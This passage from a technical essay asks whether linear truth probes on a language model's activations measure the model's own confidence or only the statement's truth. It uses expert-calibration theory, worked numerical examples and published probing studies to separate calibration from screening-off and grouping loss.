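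Simon French went further in *Calibration and the Expert Problem* (1986), suggesting that calibration "cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker". An invented record shows why this is plausible. A meteorologist gives a 2/3 chance of rain equally often in summer and winter. It rains on half of those days in summer and five-sixths of them in winter, or two-thirds overall. A listener who pools the whole year finds him perfectly calibrated and adopts his number. Another, who separates the seasons, takes the same forecast to mean 1/2 in summer and 5/6 in winter. Both listeners have calculated correctly, and the meteorologist's own probability is 2/3 in either case.

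The listener's assumptions also determine which formula she should use. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derived two of the standard ones from Bayes' theorem. If she specifies only the average report she expects from each expert, and requires her formula to meet a certain consistency condition, she gets a weighted sum of her own probability and theirs. If she instead assumes the experts' reports are independent of one another, both when the event is true and when it is false, she gets a product formula. With a prior of 0.1 and a report of 0.8, an equally weighted average gives 0.45, while the product formula gives 0.31.

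A listener can reach a probability that none of her advisers holds, even when she considers each of them calibrated. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) describes an urn with 25 white and 25 black marbles. Someone secretly marks one marble and puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random. An expert, Ivy, counts seven white marbles in the jar and reports a credence of 0.7 that the marked marble is white. The nine unmarked marbles then go back into the urn, and nine new random draws join the marked marble in the jar. A second expert, Zack, also counts seven white marbles and reports 0.7.

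A listener who had heard only one of them should adopt 0.7. Having heard both, he should move to

(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.84,

because the marked marble is the only one certain to be in both jars, and each jar is separate evidence about its colour. If both experts had seen the same ten marbles, he should stay at 0.7. Weatherson concludes that the right response depends on how the experts' evidence is related, which their two numbers don't reveal.

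### From an adviser to a language model

Lindley and colleagues wrote about people, but the external approach doesn't require q to be an opinion. It works for any observation that is more common when the event is true than when it is false, or the other way round. The observer who fits a truth probe can therefore put the activation vector h in place of q:

p(A | h) ∝ p(h | A) × p(A).

| In the model of 1978 | With a meteorologist | With a truth probe |
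|---|---|---|
| Subject | the meteorologist | the language model |
| Event A | rain tomorrow | the statement is true |
| True probability π | what he really thinks | the model's credence, if it has one |
| Data q | the probability he states | the activations h |
| Investigator | the listener | the observer who fits the probe |
| External result p(A given the data) | the listener's probability of rain | what the probe score estimates |
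| Internal result p(π given the data) | an estimate of what he really thinks | an estimate of the model's credence |

The external approach requires example activations for both true and false statements, along with a base rate, and the labelled statements provide these. A logistic probe fits p(A | h) directly instead of estimating p(h | A) and p(A) separately.

An observer can thus use the activations to predict either whether a statement is true or the model's credence in it. A probe fitted to truth labels predicts whether the statement is true. Fitting a probe to predict the credence would require labels that give the model's credence in each training statement. Suppose that 100 statements produce the same activation vector, that the model has a credence of 0.8 in each, and that 60 of them are true. For this vector, a probe fitted to truth labels with squared error should output 0.6, and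 a probe fitted to the credences should output 0.8. More truth-labelled data of the same kind, or better recalibration, would only bring the first probe closer to 0.6.

Nobody has a list of the model's own credences to use as labels. An observer could use the model's stated confidence instead, but her probe would then predict what the model writes, and she would still have to show that the model's stated confidence matches its actual credence.

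### How good is the analogy?

When an adviser says the probability of rain is 2/3, the listener can take that number at face value. If it rains on only half of the days when he says this, the adviser has made a mistake. The entries of an activation vector are not stated probabilities. The scale from 0 to 1 comes from the probe and the labels, so if the probe's scores are badly calibrated, the observer has made the mistake.

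The same goes for coherence. Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a score of 0.97 and "Paris is not in France" a score of 0.2, which add up to 1.17 instead of 1. In the 1978 model, the investigator is coherent by assumption, and such an inconsistency would be the subject's. Here it could come entirely from the observer's probe.

A language model's stated confidence matches q much more closely. Sarfati and colleagues studied an overconfident news forecaster. A reader who knows its record should treat its 0.93 as 0.70, just as the listener treats the meteorologist's 2/3 as 1/2. The reader can't tell from the record whether the forecaster was 93% confident.

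The assumption that the data depend on the event only through π is also less plausible for activations than for an honest adviser's stated number. Suppose the meteorologist rubs an old knee injury whenever the air pressure drops, without noticing that he does it. A listener watching him would learn something about tomorrow's rain that plays no part in his opinion. Activations may contain many such clues. A sentence's topic or style can be correlated with its truth in the observer's dataset, and the activations can carry that information whether or not the model uses it to judge the sentence. The probe will use any of this information that lowers its loss. Activations are therefore better evidence about the statement than about the model's opinion of it, and this difference from advice strengthens the case for the observer's reading.

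The analogy is weakest for π, the coherent probabilities that Lindley and colleagues assume the subject has "in some sense" but distorts when he states them. They present this assumption as a compromise between treating people as coherent and denying that they are. It has some support when the subject is a person. The man whose five probabilities added up to 0.83 can notice the error, think again and decide whether the corrected numbers are what he meant. He also made plans and weighed risks before anyone asked him for numbers.

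The internal calculation can't supply this support, because it returns an answer for any numbers. If five numbers from dice rolls added up to 0.83, the same formula would raise each by 0.034, and we would have to accept the results as the dice's true probabilities. An observer who extracted a coherent set of probabilities from a language model's activations would face the same problem, since she would have assumed that there was a π to recover. The external approach doesn't need that assumption. Lindley and colleagues note that the investigator can assess p(q | A) without going through π, and an observer with labelled statements does much the same when she fits a probe. Her probability that the composer claim is true can be sound even if the language model has no degree of confidence in it.

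## When would the probe's score equal the model's confidence?

Suppose the language model has a degree of confidence c in each statement, between 0 and 1, and its activations h determine c. The observer's ideal score, E[Y | h], is the share of true statements among those that produce the activations h. This score equals c for every statement exactly when the model is calibrated and, once c is known, the activations provide no further information about whether the statement is true.

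### The two conditions

The calibration condition is E[Y | c] = c. Among the statements in which the model has confidence 0.7, 70% are true, and likewise for every other confidence level. The model's confidence can meet this condition whether or not the probe is calibrated.

The screening-off condition is E[Y | h] = E[Y | c]. It means that once the observer knows how confident the model is in a statement, she learns nothing more from the model's activations about whether the statement is true. The condition would fail if, for example, she could tell from the activations which statements contain "not", and those statements were true less often than others in which the model was equally confident.

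Assume first that both conditions hold. Screening off lets us replace E[Y | h] with E[Y | c], and calibration lets us replace E[Y | c] with c, so E[Y | h] = c.

Now assume that E[Y | h] = c for every activation vector that occurs, and collect all the statements in which the model has confidence 0.7. They may come from many different activation vectors, but by assumption 70% of the statements behind each vector are true, so 70% of the whole collection is true. The same reasoning works at every level of confidence. In symbols,

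E[Y | c] = E[ E[Y | h] | c ] = E[ c | c ] = c,

where the first step relies on h determining c, so that sorting statements by c only merges groups that h had already separated. This gives the calibration condition. Since E[Y | h] and E[Y | c] both equal c, they equal each other, which is the screening-off condition.

When the conditions fail, the size of the gap can be divided between them. *Calibrating sufficiently* splits the error of any score computed from a set of features. With the model's confidence as the score and its activations as the features, the average squared gap is

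E[(E[Y | h] − c)²] = E[(E[Y | h] − E[Y | c])²] + E[(E[Y | c] − c)²].

The first term on the right, known as the grouping loss, is due to a failure of screening off. The second is due to the model's miscalibration. Neither term can be negative, so the gap is 0 only if both are 0.

### An example with 1,000 statements

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 statements, the model has confidence 0.9 in 600, of which 360 are true, and confidence 0.7 in the other 400, of which 280 are true. Its activations also contain a feature that splits the 400 into two groups of 200, one with 180 true statements and the other with 100. No feature in the activations splits the 600.

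| Statements | Model's confidence | Number true | Ideal probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.9 | 360 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 180 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 100 | 0.5 |

The model is overconfident in the first row. Its confidence still carries all the relevant information, because the activations don't separate the true statements from the false ones. This row contributes 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.054 to the average squared gap.

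In the other two rows, the model is calibrated because its confidence is 0.7 and 280 of the 400 statements are true. The probe is also calibrated, because 90% of the statements it scores at 0.9 are true and 50% of those it scores at 0.5 are true. But the model's confidence and the probe's score differ by 0.2 on every statement in these rows, which adds 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016 to the gap, all of it grouping loss.

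Suppose the observer knew c and recalibrated it, changing 0.9 to 0.6 and leaving 0.7 as it is. This would remove the 0.054 but not the 0.016, because recalibration gives the same value to any two statements in which the model is equally confident.

The four calibrated probes compared earlier disagreed in the same way. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) defines when one forecast contains all the useful information in another. If both are calibrated, each value of the less informed forecast must be an average of the better informed forecast's values. For example, the model's 0.7 is the average of the probe's 0.9 and 0.5.

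Grouping loss also occurs in practice. In *Beyond calibration* (2022), Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux estimated a lower bound on it by dividing cases with similar scores into regions and comparing how often the outcome occurred in each. They found grouping loss in pre-trained image and language classifiers, especially on data unlike the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same method to language models' confidence scores.

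Showing that the model's confidence is wrong does not make it equal to the probe's score. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) proves that when two models of individual probabilities disagree substantially, people who agree on the data can use the disagreement to show that at least one model is wrong, and then improve it. Two people who followed this procedure would revise their probabilities until they nearly agreed. In the example, the observer would collect the 200 statements on which her score is 0.2 above the model's confidence, find that 180 are true, and conclude that 0.7 was too low. That conclusion presupposes that the model's confidence was 0.7, and it stays at 0.7 because the language model takes no part in the procedure.

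### When the model is confidently wrong

Suppose the model's confidence in the popular myth it treats as fact is 0.95. An observer fits a probe that scores this false statement at 0.7. With more labelled examples, she fits a second probe that scores it at 0.3, and then a third that scores it at 0.05. The squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.09 to 0.0025, while the distance from the model's confidence grows from 0.25 to 0.65 to 0.90. Once the score for a false statement is below the model's confidence, lowering it further reduces the error but increases the distance from that confidence.

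If the observer read the third probe's 0.05 as the model's confidence, she would wrongly conclude that the model rejects the myth. The score is low because the myth is false and the probe is accurate. Reading scores this way would make the model look better informed as the probe improved, so an observer can't rely on it to find out where a model is confidently mistaken.

The usual ways of choosing between probes make this worse because they measure how well a probe predicts truth. Suppose the observer in the 1,000-statement example could also choose a probe that reproduced the model's confidence exactly. Its Brier score would be 0.282, compared with 0.212 for the ideal truth probe. Its AUROC would be 0.45, compared with 0.64, and would fall slightly below chance because the model is more confident in the group with the lower share of true statements. An observer who chose by these scores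 would discard the probe that measures the model's confidence.

When a model is confident in a wrong answer, the probe's score can fall below that confidence only if the activations distinguish the error from a correct answer, and sometimes they barely do. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked models to complete factual sentences and sorted the wrong answers into two kinds. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned a strong association between the two names. It may also name a city for someone obscure without any such association. To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked attention from the words naming the person and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. If it changed by more than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as driven by association.

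For the Llama model, detection methods had an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93 when separating correct answers from errors without an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when the errors were driven by association. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, and that false associations look much like true ones.

Their data for Llama contained 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 errors driven by association. If the activations didn't separate the two groups, the ideal score for every answer would be 3,506 / 4,912, or 0.71. Suppose the model's confidence in every answer is 0.95, which a shared recall mechanism makes plausible but doesn't establish. The score would still differ from the confidence, this time because the model was miscalibrated, as with the 600 statements in the example. If the activations did separate the errors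 from the correct answers, the ideal score for the errors would be even lower.

A probe that is poor at detecting truth may be closer to the model's own attitude. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied wrong answers that a model could have recognised as wrong. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton" but give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. The models retracted such answers at most about a quarter of the time. Yang and Jia fitted probes to correct and incorrect answers from other question sets and applied them to these answers. The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia infer that the probes measure what the model believes while it is answering, which can conflict with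 what it can recall when asked separately.

Retracting an answer is only one sign of low confidence, and a probe can predict retractions without measuring degree of belief on any particular scale. Still, an observer who cared only about truth would count these probes as failures. She would probably add the model's own wrong answers to the training set, labelled as wrong, and fit the probe again. If the activations contained any other clue to those errors, the new probe would use it, and might no longer predict retractions as the old one did. It would then lose what made the old probe informative about the model.

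### Why equality would not be identity

Even if both conditions hold in some population, so that the score and the model's confidence agree on every statement, they are still different quantities, because the observer can change the score without changing the model's confidence. When she refits the probe for a population with 10% true statements instead of 50%, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.31, as calculated earlier, while the model's activations and hence its confidence stay the same.

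The refit breaks only the calibration condition. Every statement in which the model has confidence 0.8 now gets a score of 0.31, and every other confidence level likewise moves to a single new score. The score can therefore still be worked out from c, and once c is known, the activations still give no further information about whether a statement is true. But the model is now overconfident, since only 31% of the statements in which it has confidence 0.8 are true. This is only because the observer chose a different population. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, the score can equal a given confidence strictly between 0 and 1 at no more than one base rate.

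An observer who knew that the two conditions held in her population could use the probe to measure the model's confidence there, since measurement requires only that the score equal the confidence. Saying that the score *is* the model's confidence requires more, because the claim would have to remain true if the score were rescaled without changing the model. Similarly, a thermometer that reads 20 in a room at 20 degrees measures the temperature well, but the reading is not itself the temperature, since repainting the scale changes the reading without making the room warmer or cooler.

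### Why labelled statements can't settle it

The observer in the 1,000-statement example sees three activation patterns, counts how often the statements with each pattern are true, and gets 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The model's confidence could be 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, as stipulated. It could also be 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, in which case both conditions would hold, or the model could have no degrees of confidence. Her counts would be the same in each case. More labelled statements would make the three frequencies more precise but wouldn't show which case was true, just as more rain data wouldn't show what the meteorologist thought.

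Testing either condition requires values of the model's confidence, c, that don't come from the truth labels. If the observer takes c from the probe itself, the equality holds trivially. If she instead chooses the candidate for c that makes the model best calibrated, on the ground that interpretation should be charitable, she is assuming the calibration condition rather than testing it.

Some test sets exclude the cases that could distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for the model's belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, checked by sampling five responses to each question. This measures belief independently of the probe. However, the test set leaves out every question on which the default belief is false. That suits the experiment, which tests whether probes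 can recover knowledge that the model contradicts while playing a role. But the filter also makes the truth labels and the belief labels identical, so a perfect probe for truth and a perfect probe for belief would get the same results.

The candidates for c that researchers have tried don't reliably agree with truth probes. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Miao and Ungar found the direction of a linear probe for accuracy to be nearly at right angles to the direction behind a model's stated confidence, so moving the activations along one hardly affects a reading taken along the other. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people in a role-played era believed is also nearly at right angles to the truth probe. These results show that the activations carry several signals that one might call belief. They can't by themselves show that either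 condition fails, because stated confidence or the beliefs of a role-played character may not be the model's confidence.

The screening-off condition has a testable consequence for any candidate that appears in the model's output. If the candidate screened off the activations from truth, an observer who already made full use of it would gain nothing by adding the activations. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran a similar test on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They predicted errors from the prompt, the answer, token probabilities, agreement between repeated samples and, on one of the two tasks, the model's explicit confidence. They then added a score computed from the activations and measured how much the AUROC rose.

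On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, it rose by 0.029 for the Qwen model and 0.060 for the Llama model. The Llama gain was 0.039 when the first predictor also included the full text of the response. When the models had to produce the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, though the confidence intervals excluded zero.

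The multiple-choice gains are evidence against the idea that a number in the model's output, such as an answer probability, screens off the activations. They don't rule it out, because Li and colleagues represented the text by the frequencies of words and character sequences and combined everything with logistic regression. The activations may have supplied information that was already in the output but that this predictor couldn't extract. The tiny gains on the other task don't show that confidence screened off the activations there, either. For Qwen, the identifier string alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983, so anything else could add little. The test also doesn't cover a confidence that the model never expresses in its output.

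### Confidence in places the probe doesn't read

The proof assumes that h determines c. A typical probe reads one layer at one token, while the model's confidence, if it has any, may depend on activations elsewhere. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* criticises the habit of reading only the last token. The sentence "The city of Riga is in Latvia." first has a truth value at "Latvia", and the model need not carry all the relevant information forward to the full stop.

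When the probe misses part of what determines c, it can at best recover an average, just as the best probe gave 0.7 to two partial solutions with success rates of 90% and 50%. If a fraction c of the statements with any given read activations h and confidence c are true, then

E[Y | h] = E[c | h],

the model's average confidence over the statements that the probe can't tell apart.

If half the confidences are 0.9 and half are 0.1, that average is 0.5. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* says that a score of 0.5 may mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe discriminates poorly, and that the two are indistinguishable without calibration. But calibration doesn't distinguish them either, since the 0.5 in this case is perfectly calibrated even though the model is never uncertain.

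The probe may also pick up information that the model's confidence leaves out, so that neither the score nor the confidence contains all the information in the other. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that the joint distribution of several calibrated forecasts can be consistent with many different probabilities for the event given all the forecasts. Even an observer who knew the score and c, and that both were calibrated, might therefore not know what probability to assign.

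A probe that reads more of the activations has a different problem. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions about how developers initialise and train a transformer, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activations at the last token. They also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six language models and found no two prompts with identical activations. For statements with a fixed truth value, the ideal score given the full vector is therefore always 0 or 1. That score could equal the model's confidence only if the model were certain, and right, about every statement.

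In practice, probes ignore most differences between activation vectors. So the ideal score that might match an ordinary, uncertain confidence is that of a restricted probe, which groups statements by only some features of h. The proof still works if h stands for those features, provided that they determine c. But the observer chooses the features when she decides which layer and token to read and what kind of function to fit. She can use truth labels to find which choice best predicts truth, but not which one groups statements the way the model's confidence does.

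## Does a better-calibrated probe reveal hidden confidence?

Researchers often find that a probe's scores match the share of correct answers better than the probabilities a language model writes. But the observer fits the probe to labelled outcomes, which can make its scores well calibrated whatever the model's own confidence is. The better match therefore doesn't show that the model has a well-calibrated internal confidence and reports it badly. A fair comparison also recalibrates the model's stated probabilities on the same labels. Even if the probe still does better, it may be using information that has no effect on how sure the model is.

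### Probes and answers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of getting a verdict from the early language models GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. To query a model, they asked it a question and compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. To probe it, they fitted a linear classifier to its final-layer activations, using question-and-answer pairs labelled correct or incorrect. The datasets were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions, each cut down to one right and one wrong answer) and CREAK (true and false factual claims).

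| Dataset and model | Query accuracy | Probe accuracy | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probes were also better calibrated. GPT-J's answer probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on SciQ but poorly calibrated on the other two datasets, while its probes did well on all three.

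If the models knew the answers and misreported them, there should be many questions on which the probe is confidently right and the query is confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. They were more common on CREAK, but the probe also made more errors there. In most disagreements, either the probe or the query had low confidence.

The last column of the table shows the results for a weighted average of the two probabilities. This average beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the answer probabilities contained useful information that the linear probe had missed. Adding them would not have helped if the probe had already recovered all the relevant information in the model and the answers only reflected that information less accurately.

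Liu and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the probe, because it learns from many labelled examples and the query uses none. To see how much this mattered, they trained GPT-2 XL further on true question-and-answer pairs. Querying the retrained model beat probing the original by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, but probing the original still led by 1.7% on BoolQ. This shows that labels can improve a model's answers as much as they improve a probe, or more. It doesn't reveal what knowledge the original model contained, because retraining changes the model.

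### The overconfident forecaster

Sarfati and colleagues make the same kind of comparison in their forecasting study, using newer models and a stated confidence. Their main model, with 8 billion parameters, receives a question about a news event, usually with several retrieved articles. It writes out its reasoning, an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. The researchers explain in the prompt that a version of the Brier score will determine its reward. Across a wide range of sampling settings, the model's stated probability averaged about 50%, and its answers were right about 37% of the time.

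The researchers trained the probe on the forecaster's answers to about 52,000 questions, with one answer per question. Another language model judged whether each answer matched what had happened, and the probe learned to predict that judgement from the forecaster's activations. They then tested the probe on 3,020 answers to 302 new questions.

This test produced the calibration errors given earlier, 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence, with almost equal AUROCs. The stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 but poorly calibrated above it, where answers with a stated confidence of 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. The probe was also better calibrated on questions from other sources, with errors of 0.064 against 0.089 on sports questions and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera.

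The researchers repeated the experiment on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, which they did not retrain.

| | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, probe | 0.054 | 0.102 |
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.287 | 0.255 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.669 | 0.691 |
| Probe's AUROC advantage after removing leaks | 0.055 (−0.006 to 0.111) | 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149) |

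The last row addresses a weakness in the set-up. These probes use activations from the prompt and the written reasoning, up to just before the final answer. If the reasoning contains a draft answer or a probability, the probe may be picking up what the model has written. For Flash, the researchers kept only the 423 of 2,960 answers that had a usable stated confidence and no draft answer in the reasoning. For Air, they dropped answers whose reasoning mentioned a probability, which left 1,747. The probe still had a clear ranking advantage for Air, but for Flash the 95% confidence interval for the advantage included zero.

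### Where the calibration comes from

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that their probe "recovers the well-calibrated confidence that the model's own verbalization distorts". On this view, when the forecaster writes 0.93, it has a lower, more accurate confidence that it does not report.

Another explanation is that the probe's accuracy came from the outcome labels. About 70% of the forecasts stated at 0.93 came true, so a probe fitted to similar forecasts will give these forecasts scores averaging about 0.70, regardless of how confident the model itself was in them. In an appendix, the researchers attribute the probe's calibration to minimising log loss on outcome labels.

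Labels can do the same for inputs that are clearly not confidence, such as the word counts mentioned earlier. *Pinocchio* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty without access to activations, includes a comparison method that predicts correctness from response length alone.

The decisive control is to recalibrate the model's stated confidence with the same labels used for the probe, then compare the two on new answers. If the probe is no longer better calibrated, the observer has no reason to attribute its original advantage to hidden confidence.

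Platt scaling, the logistic recalibration that Mishra and colleagues applied to their probes, can replace a stated confidence c with

1 / (1 + exp(−(a × log(c / (1 − c)) + b))),

where the observer fits the numbers a and b to the labels. As long as a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task.

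To match two of the forecaster's results, a curve must turn 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44, which gives a = 0.73 and b = −1.04. But that curve also turns 0.50 into 0.26, although the forecaster was nearly calibrated below 0.5. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that never go down, is more flexible. It can lower the high values and leave the low ones nearly as they are.

The forecaster's stated confidence ranked its answers as well as the probe did, so adjusting that confidence with a suitable curve might remove most of the difference in calibration. The forecasting comparison used the stated confidence without this adjustment, so we would expect the gap between 0.044 and 0.093 on either explanation.

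A separate experiment in the same study includes the control. Sarfati and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with DCPO, a method meant to improve both its reasoning and the calibration of its stated confidence. They fitted a probe to the model's work on about 4,000 practice questions and tested it on 580 answers to 145 competition problems. After isotonic regression, the stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The size of this advantage is unclear, because the paper gives the difference as 0.040, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.074, but the two figures are only 0.018 apart. Recalibrated stated confidence could also have a lower calibration error than the probe on questions closer to the practice set.

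Before this training, the model gave the opposite result. Its probe had a calibration error of 0.083, while the best alternative, a recalibrated token probability, had an error of 0.270. This shows that recalibration can fail, but it isn't a counterexample for stated confidence, because the untrained model had not been asked to state one. A curve fitted to one set of questions may be wrong for another, just as a probe may be.

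Recalibration cannot improve ranking, and the probe ranked answers better in both mathematics models. In the DCPO model its AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, again a token probability. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, warn that better calibration doesn't necessarily identify more errors. A defender of hidden confidence could therefore argue from the probe's ranking instead of its calibration.

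### What better ranking adds

When a probe ranks answers better than the model's stated confidence does, the activations contain information about correctness that the stated confidence leaves out. That information might be a confidence the model doesn't express, or something about the question that makes a correct answer more likely.

The forecasting study is an example of the second kind. The forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions when one of the supplied articles contained the answer, but on only 26% to 33% of the others. If the articles contain the answer for 12% of questions, and the model is right 90% of the time with it and 30% without it, a detector that recorded only whether the answer was in the articles would have an AUROC of about 0.64. The actual probes reached about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they must have used more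 than the presence of the answer. They could combine it with the topic, the length of the list of plausible answers and other signs of difficulty.

If the information is about the question, another model's activations should contain it too. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave all three models the same questions and fitted probes to predict whether one model, the target, would answer correctly. Some probes used the target's own activations, and others used a different model's.

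On mathematics questions, the other models' activations worked as well as the target's own. On factual questions, they worked about as well for two of the three targets. So a probe on Llama's activations can give a useful probability that Qwen will be right, but that probability can hardly be Qwen's own confidence.

But the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a sign that Llama would succeed was usually a sign that Qwen would too. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The target's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none in mathematics. The factual result is evidence that a model's activations contain information specific to its own chances of success, such as whether it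 has recalled a fact. But the advantage is small, and successful recall is not the same as confidence.

An observer can sometimes predict whether an answer is correct without using activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had language models write conclusions from logical premises, and fitted probes to predict which conclusions were correct. They also fitted a predictor to ten features of the answer's text, covering its length, format and completeness. When they labelled answers by matching keywords, the text predictor had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two language models judged the answers instead, the text predictor did much better than the probe on a 4-billion-parameter model, with 0.947 against 0.818 under a strict standard of correctness. The text predictor did well because the models often failed by writing fragments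 or unfinished conclusions, which are visible in the text.

### Probe scores that move with the forecasts

Another argument for hidden confidence rests on changes in the probe's score. Sarfati and colleagues altered the forecaster's prompts and measured how much the stated probability and the probe's score changed. In 1,303 cases they removed one news article, and in 489 they inserted a misleading article written by another language model. The two numbers moved in the same direction 83.6% of the time, and the sizes of their changes had a rank correlation of 0.565.

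In 107 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 0.05 but changed the written reasoning no more than rerunning the same prompt would. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these cases. This is useful for auditing a model because the activations showed an effect of the missing article that the written reasoning did not reveal.

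The same results would appear if the article affected the stated probability and the probe's score separately. Suppose a question asks who will win a prize, and an article names the winner. The forecaster gives the right name and states 0.9 with the article, but guesses and states 0.5 without it. The probe's score also falls without the article, because in its training data the activations produced by such articles usually went with correct answers. Both numbers depend on the activations, which the article changes, but neither number has to measure the other, and the model need not contain a third number that both measure.

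Fifty percent is also the wrong benchmark for the agreement in direction. If both numbers fell in 80% of cases, independently of each other, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The correlation of 0.641 between the signed movements suggests more than a shared tendency to fall, though mixing removals with insertions could contribute to it. A common cause can also explain a close relationship, since the same article affects both numbers by similar amounts when it matters a lot.

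To separate the explanations, an experimenter would need to change the quantity the probe measures and see whether the stated probability changes too. The articles would have to stay the same, because changing an article alters many things in the activations at once. Steering experiments attempt this by altering the activations directly.

Another result from the same study somewhat favours the stated number. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer immediately, without reasoning, its average stated confidence on each question was almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions. Something in the model therefore fixes most of its stated confidence before it starts to reason. If the model's own confidence should be something stable, whatever produces the stated number is at least as good a candidate for it as the probe's score.

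### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues also designed a test in which fragments and formatting didn't reveal the answer. They showed the language model Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in half of the 1,200 trials, and in the rest a single change of meaning had made it invalid. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures it hadn't been trained on.

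Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the model's output. The difference between the numbers the model computes for the tokens "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.887, with no probe and no training. This difference was larger for most valid conclusions than for most invalid ones, but always above zero, so the model always answered "YES". Subtracting one fitted constant from the difference raised accuracy to 81.0%. In larger models of the same family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only about 0.01 higher than the output's.

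The constant still contains information from the observer. Villuri and colleagues got the same 81.0% by placing the threshold at the median, which counts half of the conclusions as valid. This works because the observer knows that half of them are valid. If 900 of 1,000 conclusions were valid, the median rule would reject at least 400 valid ones. Judging by its original answers, the model could have been more than 50% confident in every conclusion, and usually more confident in the valid ones. The answers don't show that it privately rejected the invalid ones.

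Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as subtracting the constant. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the order of the trials stayed much the same. But the examples changed the input, so the language model computed different numbers. If the model has a confidence, the examples may have changed it, whereas subtracting a constant afterwards could not have.

Much of the probe's success also came from the wording of the conclusions. A probe reached 0.817 without the premises, compared with 0.962 with them, because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible on their own. The researchers therefore built a spatial task without this giveaway. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must classify a proposed final position as right or wrong. Every wrong position is the right answer for another path with the same number of moves.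 A probe given only the proposed position can therefore do no better than chance, and its AUROC was 0.500.

For paths of four to six moves, the output had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance. For paths of two or three moves, the output had 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The wording of the answer can't explain this difference, so it is better evidence that the activations contain results of the model's own computation that barely affect its output. Those results needn't be a verdict on the answer, though, because a feature that recorded only whether the proposed position lay on the same side of the grid as the longest move would also help a probe. The effect comes from one very small model on an artificial task, so it is hard to know how general it is.

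### Information present, information used and confidence held

Information about an answer is present in the activations if an observer can extract it. The model uses that information if it affects the model's output. The model has its own confidence in a claim if one of its states functions as its degree of certainty about that claim, as the traveller's credence does for the museum's opening hours.

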